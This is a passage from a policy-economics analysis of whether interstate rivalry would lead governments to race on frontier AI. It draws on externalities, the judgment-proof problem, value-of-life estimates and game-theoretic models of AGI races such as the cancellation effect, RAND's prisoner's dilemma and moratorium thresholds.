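# Interstate competition as a source of racing incentives for governments

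## Why governments are expected to price catastrophe, and the case for doubt

Private companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, which the industry calls frontier AI. Some people fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and many of them want governments to take charge. But governments compete with one another for military and economic advantage, and a government that fears falling behind may have its own reasons to hurry. This competition is a race when the advantage of coming first is large enough that competitors give up some safety for speed.

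The argument for government control is that a firm developing frontier AI would bear only part of the harm if its technology caused a catastrophe. Because the firm weighs its own losses against its own profits, it takes more risk than the public would want. A government is responsible for the whole public, so it would also consider the losses that the firm leaves out. On this argument, a government should hold the technology itself or direct the firms that do. Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues more bluntly in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs should not have it.

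### The harm a firm leaves out

Economists call the harm in the first step an externality, a cost of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides, and so does not enter the decision. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts externalities among the main reasons why governments intervene in the economy. The classic account comes from Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, in which one person does a paid service for another and damages third parties who cannot make him pay for it. In Pigou's examples, a landowner preserves game and his rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields, or someone builds a factory in a residential quarter and spoils the sites around it. The factory may be worth building for its owner and still leave the town worse off, because the owner does not count what the neighbours lose. This is a market failure, in which people following their own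 interests put too much money into the damaging activity.

Pigou proposed taxing a harmful activity by the amount of damage it does, so that the owner internalises the damage, or bears a cost that would otherwise fall on others. Taxes on alcohol work this way, as did the British petrol duty that paid for the roads that cars wore out. Liability has the same effect after the event, when a court makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. This is attractive for AI because a tax would require somebody to estimate the chance of a disaster in advance. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that liability directly addresses the core of the problem, because training and deploying frontier systems creates catastrophic risks that the developers do not bear.

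Liability, however, deters people only up to the value of the assets they can lose. The owners of a limited liability company can lose only what they invested, and the company can pay out only what it has. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way. If *x* is the cost of the care he takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, and *L* the loss, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. An uninsured injurer who has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, and cares only about the average outcome minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so a larger *L* doesn't lead him to take more care.

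Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. Suppose an accident would cause $5 billion in losses, and a safety measure costing $10 million would lower its probability by one percentage point. The measure would save the public $50 million in expected losses but save the utility only $1 million, because the utility can lose no more than its assets. The utility would therefore not adopt it. The utility may also build a plant that should not be built at all, so it can engage in too much risky activity as well as take too little care.

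Shavell finds this shortage of care less severe under a negligence rule, where an injurer who has taken proper care owes nothing, because a little more care can then remove the whole liability. But a court has to know what proper care is, which is hard with a new kind of AI system, and a careful firm still pays nothing for the harm it does cause. Insurance is also a limited remedy. If the man with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000, 70% of his premium goes on losses he would never have had to pay, so he may reasonably decline. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurance without exceeding its capacity, while anything much larger, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, is almost uninsurable on private markets.

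The catastrophes that drive the argument for government control are larger still. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system that kills one million people, causing damages that would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Several proposals would extend liability further. One on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier firms jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible firm can pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. Both would increase the amount of damage that could be covered, perhaps by a lot, but a large enough catastrophe would still exceed the combined assets of an industry.

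### From pricing the risk to holding the technology

If no financial liability can be large enough to make a firm careful, an alternative is to take the decision away from the firm. That raises the question of custody, meaning whether firms or a government directly control the development and deployment of the most capable systems. Custody is broader than ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that what matters is who may release a system, who gets access to it and who has the final say on its use, and that formally seizing a company is only the most extreme form of control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) studies a case near that extreme, a single project under direct government control to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. A government could establish such a project without nationalising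 any company, for instance by monopolising the computing power the work requires.

Other arguments support the same conclusion. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that private companies may be unable to make very powerful AI safe and secure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) questions the legitimacy of private development past a certain stage, when a company would be making decisions for humanity as a whole. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that developers' choices may be distorted by a winner-take-all race as well as by not having to pay for the harm they cause. It adds that markets tend to underfund safety research because even those who didn't pay for it can use the results. A government in charge of the whole effort could, in principle, end the domestic race and fund the research.

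Governments are expected to count the harm a catastrophe would cause, even though nobody would bill them for it, for reasons of politics and self-preservation. The dead would be their own citizens, the ruined businesses would be part of their tax base, and the officials responsible would have to face the survivors. This expectation is reasonable for harm within a country's borders, but the same reasons don't apply to harm abroad.

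### Nobody above the state

Pigou saw that a remedy depends on the size of the authority that applies it. He wrote that isolated speculators will not produce a well-planned town, any more than separate artists would produce a good picture by painting one square inch each, so an "authority of wider reach" has to step in. In a later chapter, he notes that public authorities often cover the wrong area for the job. Some towns of his day struggled to run their own trams and electricity because the efficient scale had become larger than any single town. He proposed a special board with boundaries drawn to fit the problem.

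A national government can draw those boundaries within its own country, but no one can draw them between countries. Nordhaus (2015), writing about climate change, calls this the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 treaty that he credits with the central principles of modern international law. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a government has the power and the legal right to internalise externalities inside its territory, by taxing its citizens or ordering them to clean their air, but international law imposes obligations on a state only if that state consents. A foreign victim therefore has no equivalent of the tax collector or the court that could reach the factory owner. Doubters should accept the article's concession that where little harm crosses the border, the world does best when each country looks after itself, so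 the four-step argument would hold up fairly well for a purely domestic AI disaster.

States might instead solve the problem by bargaining. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that taxes are unnecessary if the people who cause an externality and the people who suffer it can easily make a deal, as Econlib's *Arthur Cecil Pigou* recounts. Deals are easier to reach with fewer parties. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If only a few states can build the most advanced AI, their situation is closer to that of the two neighbours. But unlike the neighbours, states may be unable to see what each other is doing, and each may fear that another will use advanced AI to conquer it.

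Scholars have studied that fear in its own right. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), John Herz described a "security dilemma" in which groups with no higher authority over them gather power to be safe from attack, which makes other groups less safe and leads them to prepare for the worst. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, contrasts this with life inside a country. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping also gains the means to raid its neighbours' coasts, whatever it intends.

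Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum that illustrates this reasoning. It is about whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money, but that was still much better for Britain than facing a Russian railway without one of its own. The case for building was therefore stronger. Jervis points out that the memorandum leaves out the possibility that neither side would build, which would have been the cheapest outcome if a common authority could have held both sides to it.

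In Jervis's account, the dilemma is strongest when a state that holds back would lose a great deal if its rival did not. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these situations governments are in, or believe they are in.

### A different complaint from bad government

This objection is easily confused with a more familiar, general suspicion of government. Pigou warned that a market failure makes only a prima facie case for public intervention, because authorities can be ignorant, corrupt or swayed by organised interests. Public choice economists later built a school on the idea that governments fail just as markets do. The same suspicion appears in the AI debate. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, treats the current calls for control as the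 latest example of something every major technological revolution brings.

The objection from rivalry applies even to governments without the flaws these critics describe. Officials who understand the technology, take no bribes and want only what is best for their citizens would still face a rival state, with no court above them both. Pigou thought that expert commissions with long terms and freedom from electoral pressure could cure most of the defects of public management. Perhaps they could, but they would not remove the rivalry, and a better commission might even race more efficiently.

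### Three claims that need separate tests

Doubts about trusting governments with AI usually mix three claims: that states ignore harm to foreigners, that rivalry makes them accept risk to their own people, and that handing AI to states leaves the total risk unchanged. Someone can accept any one of these claims without the others.

The claim that states ignore harm to foreigners applies Pigou's idea of an externality to countries instead of factories. It doesn't depend on a race, because a state with no competitor could still impose risks on everyone else, much as countries do with greenhouse gases. How much this matters for AI depends on where the harm would fall. If a catastrophe would strike everyone, a large country's own share of the harm might be reason enough for caution, even if its government cared nothing about the rest. The test is whether a state's own losses would justify the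 precautions that a decision-maker who counted everyone's gains and losses would choose.

The claim that rivalry makes states accept risk to their own people is stranger, because the government would be taking full account of the danger to its citizens and going ahead anyway. In the railway memorandum, keeping up with the rival cost money. The same argument can hold when keeping up means risking disaster at home, provided that losing to the rival looks bad enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races for risky technology, finds that a highly adversarial state close behind the leader will cut corners on safety even though the risk is shared. Testing whether rivalry explains the risk means asking whether the same government would choose more safety if its rival disappeared or could credibly promise to wait. If it would not, the explanation lies elsewhere.

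A government could disregard foreigners, gamble under pressure from a rival and still be more careful than a firm that can lose no more than its assets. So neither of these problems shows that handing AI to states would leave the total risk unchanged, though people often write as if they did. The risk could also go up. The Cairo Review identifies the biggest danger as the United States and China each reading the other's tightening grip on its AI companies as militarisation. This is the security dilemma, with state custody itself as the step that alarms the rival. A fair comparison of state and private custody should include the rivalry between countries in both cases and change only who has custody. Firms already work in countries that compete with one another, and a government that only taxes or regulates them faces that competition too, since every delay it imposes at home gives developers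 abroad more time.

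## How much of a global catastrophe one state counts as its own loss

A selfish state has more reason to prevent a worldwide disaster when more of the harm would fall on its own citizens. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster that kills 10% of people in every country, about 830 million of the world's 8.3 billion. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so roughly 34 million of the dead would be Americans.

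American agencies put a price on deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base it on what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, which they infer mainly from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The $14.2 million is the current figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). At that price, the American deaths amount to a loss of about $480 trillion, and all the deaths together to about $11,800 trillion.

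A firm counts much less of the disaster as its own loss. If the firm whose system caused it was worth $1.75 trillion, limited liability would cap its owners' losses at that amount. The table compares such a firm with several states and with an imagined planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. It uses the American value of life throughout. The last column shows the most each should pay to remove a 1% chance of the disaster.

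| Who decides | Deaths counted | Loss counted | Share of the world's loss | Value of removing a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 830 million | $11,800 trillion | 100% | $118 trillion |
| China | 140 million | $2,000 trillion | 17% | $20 trillion |
| United States | 34 million | $480 trillion | 4% | $4.8 trillion |
| United Kingdom | 7 million | $99 trillion | 0.8% | $1 trillion |
| Denmark | 600,000 | $8.5 trillion | 0.07% | $85 billion |
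| Firm worth $1.75 trillion | none | $1.75 trillion | 0.015% | $17.5 billion |

The American government counts about 275 times as much loss as the firm does, but only about one twenty-fourth of the total. Even Denmark counts nearly five times as much as the firm. China's figure is probably too high, because people with lower incomes pay less for safety. Average income in China is about a sixth of the American level, and lowering the value of life in proportion would reduce China's loss to about $330 trillion.

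A purely selfish United States should pay $1 trillion to remove a 1% chance of the disaster. It should refuse to pay $10 trillion, although the world would gain more than ten times that amount. Ignoring foreigners changes the American decision only if the precaution costs between $4.8 trillion and $118 trillion.

These numbers are rough. The $480 trillion is about 15 times what the United States produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The figure for a 1% chance is more meaningful, because it amounts to each American paying $14,200 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and that risk is closer to the small risks on which the official value is based.

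The size of the loss also depends heavily on the price put on a life. Richard Posner, an American judge, once valued human extinction at only $600 trillion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the world, explains his calculation. Posner derived a price of $50,000 a life from what people pay to avoid low-probability risks, multiplied it by the number of people alive, and doubled the result to allow for future generations. The study calls the analysis fragile and questions its reliance on low-probability risks. At Posner's price, 34 million American deaths would be a loss of $1.7 trillion, about the same as the value of the firm in the table, so the government would no longer have more at stake than the firm. Removing a 1% chance of the disaster would still be worth $17 billion to the United States.

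A real disaster might also harm some countries more than others. If good hospitals or luck limited American deaths to 340,000, removing the 1% chance of disaster would be worth $48 billion to the US government.

### Whose deaths governments count

Governments sometimes deliberately exclude harm to foreigners when they estimate damage. The clearest evidence comes from American climate policy, where agencies have estimated the damage caused by one more ton of carbon dioxide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the scope of the estimate has changed with the president. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and estimated $50 a ton for emissions in 2030. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and estimated $1 to $8, though part of the drop came from giving less weight to future damage. The Biden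 administration returned to worldwide damage, and in 2023 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated $140 to $380. In May 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more.

People who favour the worldwide figure argue for it partly on grounds of American self-interest. Damage abroad can hurt Americans, and other countries may cut their emissions if the United States cuts its own. Such reciprocity would matter for AI too, since if an American precaution persuaded China to take the same one, both countries' precautions would protect Americans.

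So at least one powerful state sometimes ignores harm to foreigners. But Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the same government's Environmental Protection Agency would also stop putting a money value on the lives that its clean air rules save, because it considered its past valuations too uncertain. Most of the people who breathe the smoke from American power plants are Americans, so neglect of foreigners can hardly explain that decision.

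### What self-interest alone would justify

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the agencies' method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, far worse than the disaster in the example. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Combined and spread evenly over time, these come to about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

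Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of precautions, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion of that. They assume the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

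To be cautious, they assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount that benefit by 7% a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost, and about $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive. With inputs they find more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley suggest that, across all the worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems plausible, but there is no record of prevented catastrophes to check it against. On their cautious figures, the package would have to lower the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points to pay for itself.

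Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone. In this model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after a period of perhaps ten years. The best division satisfies

*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The term *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% and *η* is only 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its GDP on safety.

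In Jones's main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The country should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk only to 0.67%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. The calculations use American lives and incomes and place no value on future generations.

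In 33% of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small or when money does little to reduce it. In the main case, assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% makes the best amount zero. The argument for large spending therefore depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, and there is very little evidence on this. Jones gives equal weight to every level of effectiveness from zero to almost complete.

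Both estimates concern money spent on safety. Slowing AI down could mean much larger losses, because it would postpone whatever AI might do for medicine and economic growth. Jones mentions finding in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality. If the country that waited bore most of the losses from a long delay, the delay might not be worthwhile for that country even if it were for the world. A government's neglect of foreigners could therefore matter a lot when it decides whether to delay.

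### What governments spend

Actual spending is far smaller. Congress appropriated up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the federal AI Safety Institute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

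In the example, spending $10 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the disaster by one in 48 million. Jones's threshold of 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. He told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The United States also spends public money on AI safety outside the centre. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants from the National Science Foundation, and defence agencies pay for some research on reliable AI. Even if the total were a hundred times the centre's budget, it would be only $1 billion a year. That would match the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package and be about 0.3% of Jones's $310 billion.

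Britain spends more than the United States, although it has about a fifth as many people. The British science ministry's *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* allot the country's AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that. This is nearly £1 per person, compared with about three cents for the American centre. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, a comparison of national institutes by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also puts the United States behind.

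Both governments have money for AI. The United States pledged $5 billion in July 2026 to boost AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Britain committed $454 million to AI contracts in 2024 (Stanford HAI, *Policy and Governance*).

Governments also spend money on protection when the danger comes from a rival. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion, citing threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It expresses some regret that the defence budget is only 3.22% of GDP, which is more than three times the share that Jones considers a reasonable minimum for AI.

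Neglect of foreigners can't explain most of this gap. It would lead the United States to value prevention at a twenty-fourth of its worth to the world, but it spends far less than American lives alone would justify. Something else must be making governments undervalue the danger to their own people.

### Why a state might discount its own losses

Officials may not believe in the danger. That alone would be enough to explain low spending, since in Jones's main case a government that put the risk at 0.1% would be right to spend nothing. They might also accept the danger but doubt that money can reduce it. It is hard to tell from outside whether disbelief is sincere, because it is sometimes convenient. The Office of Management and Budget's climate guidance excludes harm to foreigners, and it also lists as an uncertainty whether emissions are changing the climate at all.

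Confidential risk assessments would be better evidence of what a government believes than public statements. If a government's own analysts put the risk at 1% and its leaders accepted the figure, disbelief could not explain a budget of only $10 million. A sharp rise in spending after a frightening incident would suggest that leaders had previously doubted the danger, though it might also mean that they had believed in it and were waiting for voters to care.

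A simple calculation suggests that short terms of office, a popular explanation, play only a modest role. If the 1% risk is spread evenly over ten years and a president cares only about the next four, the risk within those four years is about 0.4%. Removing it would still be worth $1.9 trillion to Americans. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their package passes a cost-benefit test unless the discount rate exceeds about 12% a year, which would be extreme impatience.

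A better version of the argument is that voters rarely reward a leader for preventing a disaster. Defence spending is a partial counterexample because deterrence also succeeds when nothing happens, but that spending also pays wages in many congressional districts. Comparing leaders who face elections with leaders who don't could test the argument. If China's government, whose president has no term limit, spent no more on AI safety than elected governments did, relative to what each stood to lose, elections would be a weak explanation.

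Preventing a global catastrophe is a public good because it protects every country, whether or not that country has paid. Countries can therefore free-ride by leaving the cost to others. Suppose a research programme costs $200 billion and lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would be worth about $480 billion to the United States and, at the lower value of life, about $330 billion to China. Either country should pay for it alone if the other won't, but each would prefer the other to pay, and if both wait, nobody does. Each country is then failing to buy something its own citizens need, which is a different problem from ignoring foreigners.

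Cost-sharing can solve this problem, and it can also pay for measures that no country would buy alone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth the price for a coalition.

Free-riding explains the British and American budgets poorly. If smaller countries were free-riding, the country with more to lose would usually pay while they relied on it, but Britain spends more than the United States. A country can also free-ride only on precautions that others can take. Britain can publish research that makes American systems safer, but it can't make an American company test a model before release. One could detect free-riding by checking whether a government cuts its spending when others raise theirs, and whether it agrees to pay more if they do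 too.

Rivalry works differently, because it gives a government that fears losing its lead a reason to refuse delays or tests that take months, even when these cost little money. The government has much less reason to underfund a small research centre, which hardly slows anyone down. The American centre's small budget is therefore weak evidence of racing, and disbelief or inattention seems to me a more likely cause.

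The precautions a government refuses can help distinguish these explanations. A government that doubts the danger should be reluctant to pay for any precaution. One that is free-riding should neglect shared research but guard its own systems, and one that thinks only of the next election should avoid measures whose benefits come late. A government under pressure from a rival could fund research generously, believe the worst estimates of the risk, and still refuse to wait unless it could verify that the rival was waiting too.

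## Why a disaster that would strike everyone may not stop a state from going first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) mathematically models the pressure two states put on each other as they compete to deploy AGI. In the model, neither state has more reason to hold back when the potential disaster is larger.

### How the disaster drops out of the decision

The state that deploys AGI first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost *I* to develop the system. With probability *π*, the safety level, the system works as intended and is worth *V*. The follower gets a share *S* of that value and the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. On average, the two states receive:

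- Leader: *(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*
- Follower: *SπV − (1 − π)D*

To decide whether to go first, a state compares these two payoffs. The expected loss from the disaster, *(1 − π)D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out when the state subtracts one from the other. Leading is better if *(1 − 2S)πV* is greater than *I*, which happens once *V* exceeds

*I / ((1 − 2S)π)*

This threshold for going first depends on the cost, the safety level and the follower's share. *D* does not appear in it, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

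Two other thresholds show whether deploying is a good idea. The leader breaks even, with the disaster included, when its own payoff is zero. That happens at

*(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)*

A planner who counted the losses of both states would add the two payoffs together and wait until *V* reached

*(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π*

Suppose AGI costs $10 trillion to develop and has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table gives the three thresholds for a disaster costing each state $200 trillion and for one costing ten times as much.

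| How much AGI must be worth | *D* = $200 trillion | *D* = $2,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| For a state to prefer going first | $12.5 trillion | $12.5 trillion |
| For the leader to break even | $62.5 trillion | $512.5 trillion |
| For the planner to deploy | $112.5 trillion | $1,012.5 trillion |

If AGI is worth $50 trillion and the disaster would cost $200 trillion, the leader loses $10 trillion on average by deploying. But the follower loses $40 trillion, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, so each state would rather lead. If the disaster were larger, so that the leader lost $370 trillion on average and the follower $400 trillion, leading would still be better by $30 trillion. Tan calls the range between the going-first threshold and the break-even threshold the "suicide region".

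In this example, the suicide region widens from $50 trillion to $500 trillion as the disaster gets larger. States would go first at $12.5 trillion in both cases, so the larger disaster doesn't make them deploy more often, but more of their deployments would be bad bets.

The region exists whenever the going-first threshold is below the break-even threshold. Cancelling *π* from the two formulas and multiplying out leaves *SI < (1 − 2S)(1 − π)D*, so the condition is

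*D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))*

The paper prints a different condition, which contains *V* and doesn't follow from the two thresholds. If the follower gets nothing, any disaster creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the disaster in the example has to cost more than $25 trillion to create one. How much the follower would get is disputed.

Even the planner's threshold is too low for a worldwide disaster, because Tan's planner counts only the two competitors. Americans and Chinese make up about a fifth of the world's population, so a planner who counted everyone might multiply *D* by about ten instead of two.

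Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar pattern among competing firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, once the market for AGI is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### States that think they are the safer ones

The disaster cancels out only if it is equally likely whoever goes first. Tan also considers a state that expects its own system to be safer than its rival's. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading over following is then

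*π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)*

The last term is the "saviour premium", the value of preventing the rival from deploying a more dangerous system. Unlike the rest of the formula, it grows with the size of the disaster, so a state that thinks its own system is safer has more reason to go first when the disaster would be worse. Suppose a state gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's system 75%. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the going-first threshold falls from $12.5 trillion to $6.25 trillion. At $200 trillion it falls to zero, so the state would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it in order to keep its rival from deploying first.

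This reasoning can be correct. If the rival is about to deploy a more dangerous system, and going first would prevent that, then going first makes everyone safer. But each state can believe it is the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies compete with one another.

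The premium can also be negative. If the disaster would cost $200 trillion, a state that gave itself a 75% chance and its rival an 80% chance would have a threshold of $26.7 trillion, twice what it would be without the disaster. That state would be glad to let its rival go first, though few governments are likely to see a rival this way.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People often expect a large enough shared disaster to produce restraint, because they think this is what happened with nuclear weapons. Tan argues that the two cases differ in what a state gets by waiting. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike survives, as long as its enemy also holds back, so the payoff for waiting is zero. If *π* now stands for the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them, striking first pays only when the gain exceeds

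*(I + (1 − π)D) / π*

Here *D* stays in the formula. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is $62.5 trillion for the smaller disaster and $512.5 trillion for the larger one. A real first strike would be much less likely to succeed. If its chance of success were 1%, the threshold would be $20,800 trillion even for the smaller disaster.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that Washington and Beijing may both know that AGI is unsafe and still be more afraid of the other getting it first. Waiting would not protect either of them from an accident caused by the other.

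But the nuclear calculation also assumes that the enemy will do nothing if nobody attacks it, while the AGI calculation assumes that the rival will deploy as soon as the other state holds back. A nuclear state that was sure of an imminent attack might want to strike first too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes this point with an example in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to strike if the other is going to, because it might destroy some of the missiles aimed at it.

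Tan gives no payoff for the case in which neither state deploys AGI. Suppose it is zero, and again take an AGI worth $50 trillion and a disaster that costs $200 trillion. Going first costs a state $10 trillion on average. Holding back costs $40 trillion if the rival goes and nothing if it doesn't, so holding back is better if the rival is less than 25% likely to go. If the disaster would cost $2,000 trillion, going first costs $370 trillion, and holding back costs $400 trillion if the rival goes. Holding back is then better if the rival is less than 92.5% likely to go.

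The size of the disaster matters a great deal to a state deciding whether to go first, but only if the state has some doubt that its rival will deploy.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race in which both sides can hold back. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. The first to get AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of a hastily built AGI.

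Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of being first. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Cost of the danger | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | Hold back | 60 | 30 |
| *c* = 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| *c* = 50 | Hold back | 60 | −10 |
| *c* = 50 | Accelerate | 30 | 10 |

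If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 20 however large *c* is, because both countries lose *c* either way and the cancellation effect applies again. If the rival holds back, a country that accelerates gains 20 from better odds of being first but loses *c*, because it creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. In general, accelerating against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if *(0.5 − x)(A − B)* is greater than *c*.

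When *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When *c* is 50, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other. Neither has a reason to change course if both hold back or if both accelerate. An agreement to hold back that would fail when the disaster is small could therefore last when it is bigger.

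Tan replies that the countries in RAND's model choose before a race has begun, whereas the states in his model are already racing and assume the rival is accelerating. In both models, a state that is certain its rival is racing should make the same choice, so the dispute is about whether states should be certain of this.

A country may also get more than one chance to decide. Abraham and colleagues study a version in which the countries choose again in every period until someone develops AGI. A country that breaks an agreement gets a head start only until its rival notices and accelerates too. When *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. If they choose repeatedly and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any period, a one-period head start is worth only 2, less than the 10 the country loses through the race it starts. Leaving aside whatever the countries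 earn from AI along the way, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive before the rival can respond. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain while AGI is still some way off, and it requires each country to see what the other is doing.

### How bad the disaster has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be before states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the state wins, and pausing carries none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. The harm from a disaster is measured as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 3 is three times as large as that benefit.

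The model has four possible situations, called worlds. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Trust" they are in a coordination game. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Subversion" the leading state pauses while the trailing state races to overtake it. The next table applies the model's formulas to a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. In the last column, one state has a 90% chance of winning if both follow the same policy.

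| Cost of the disaster | Evenly matched states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

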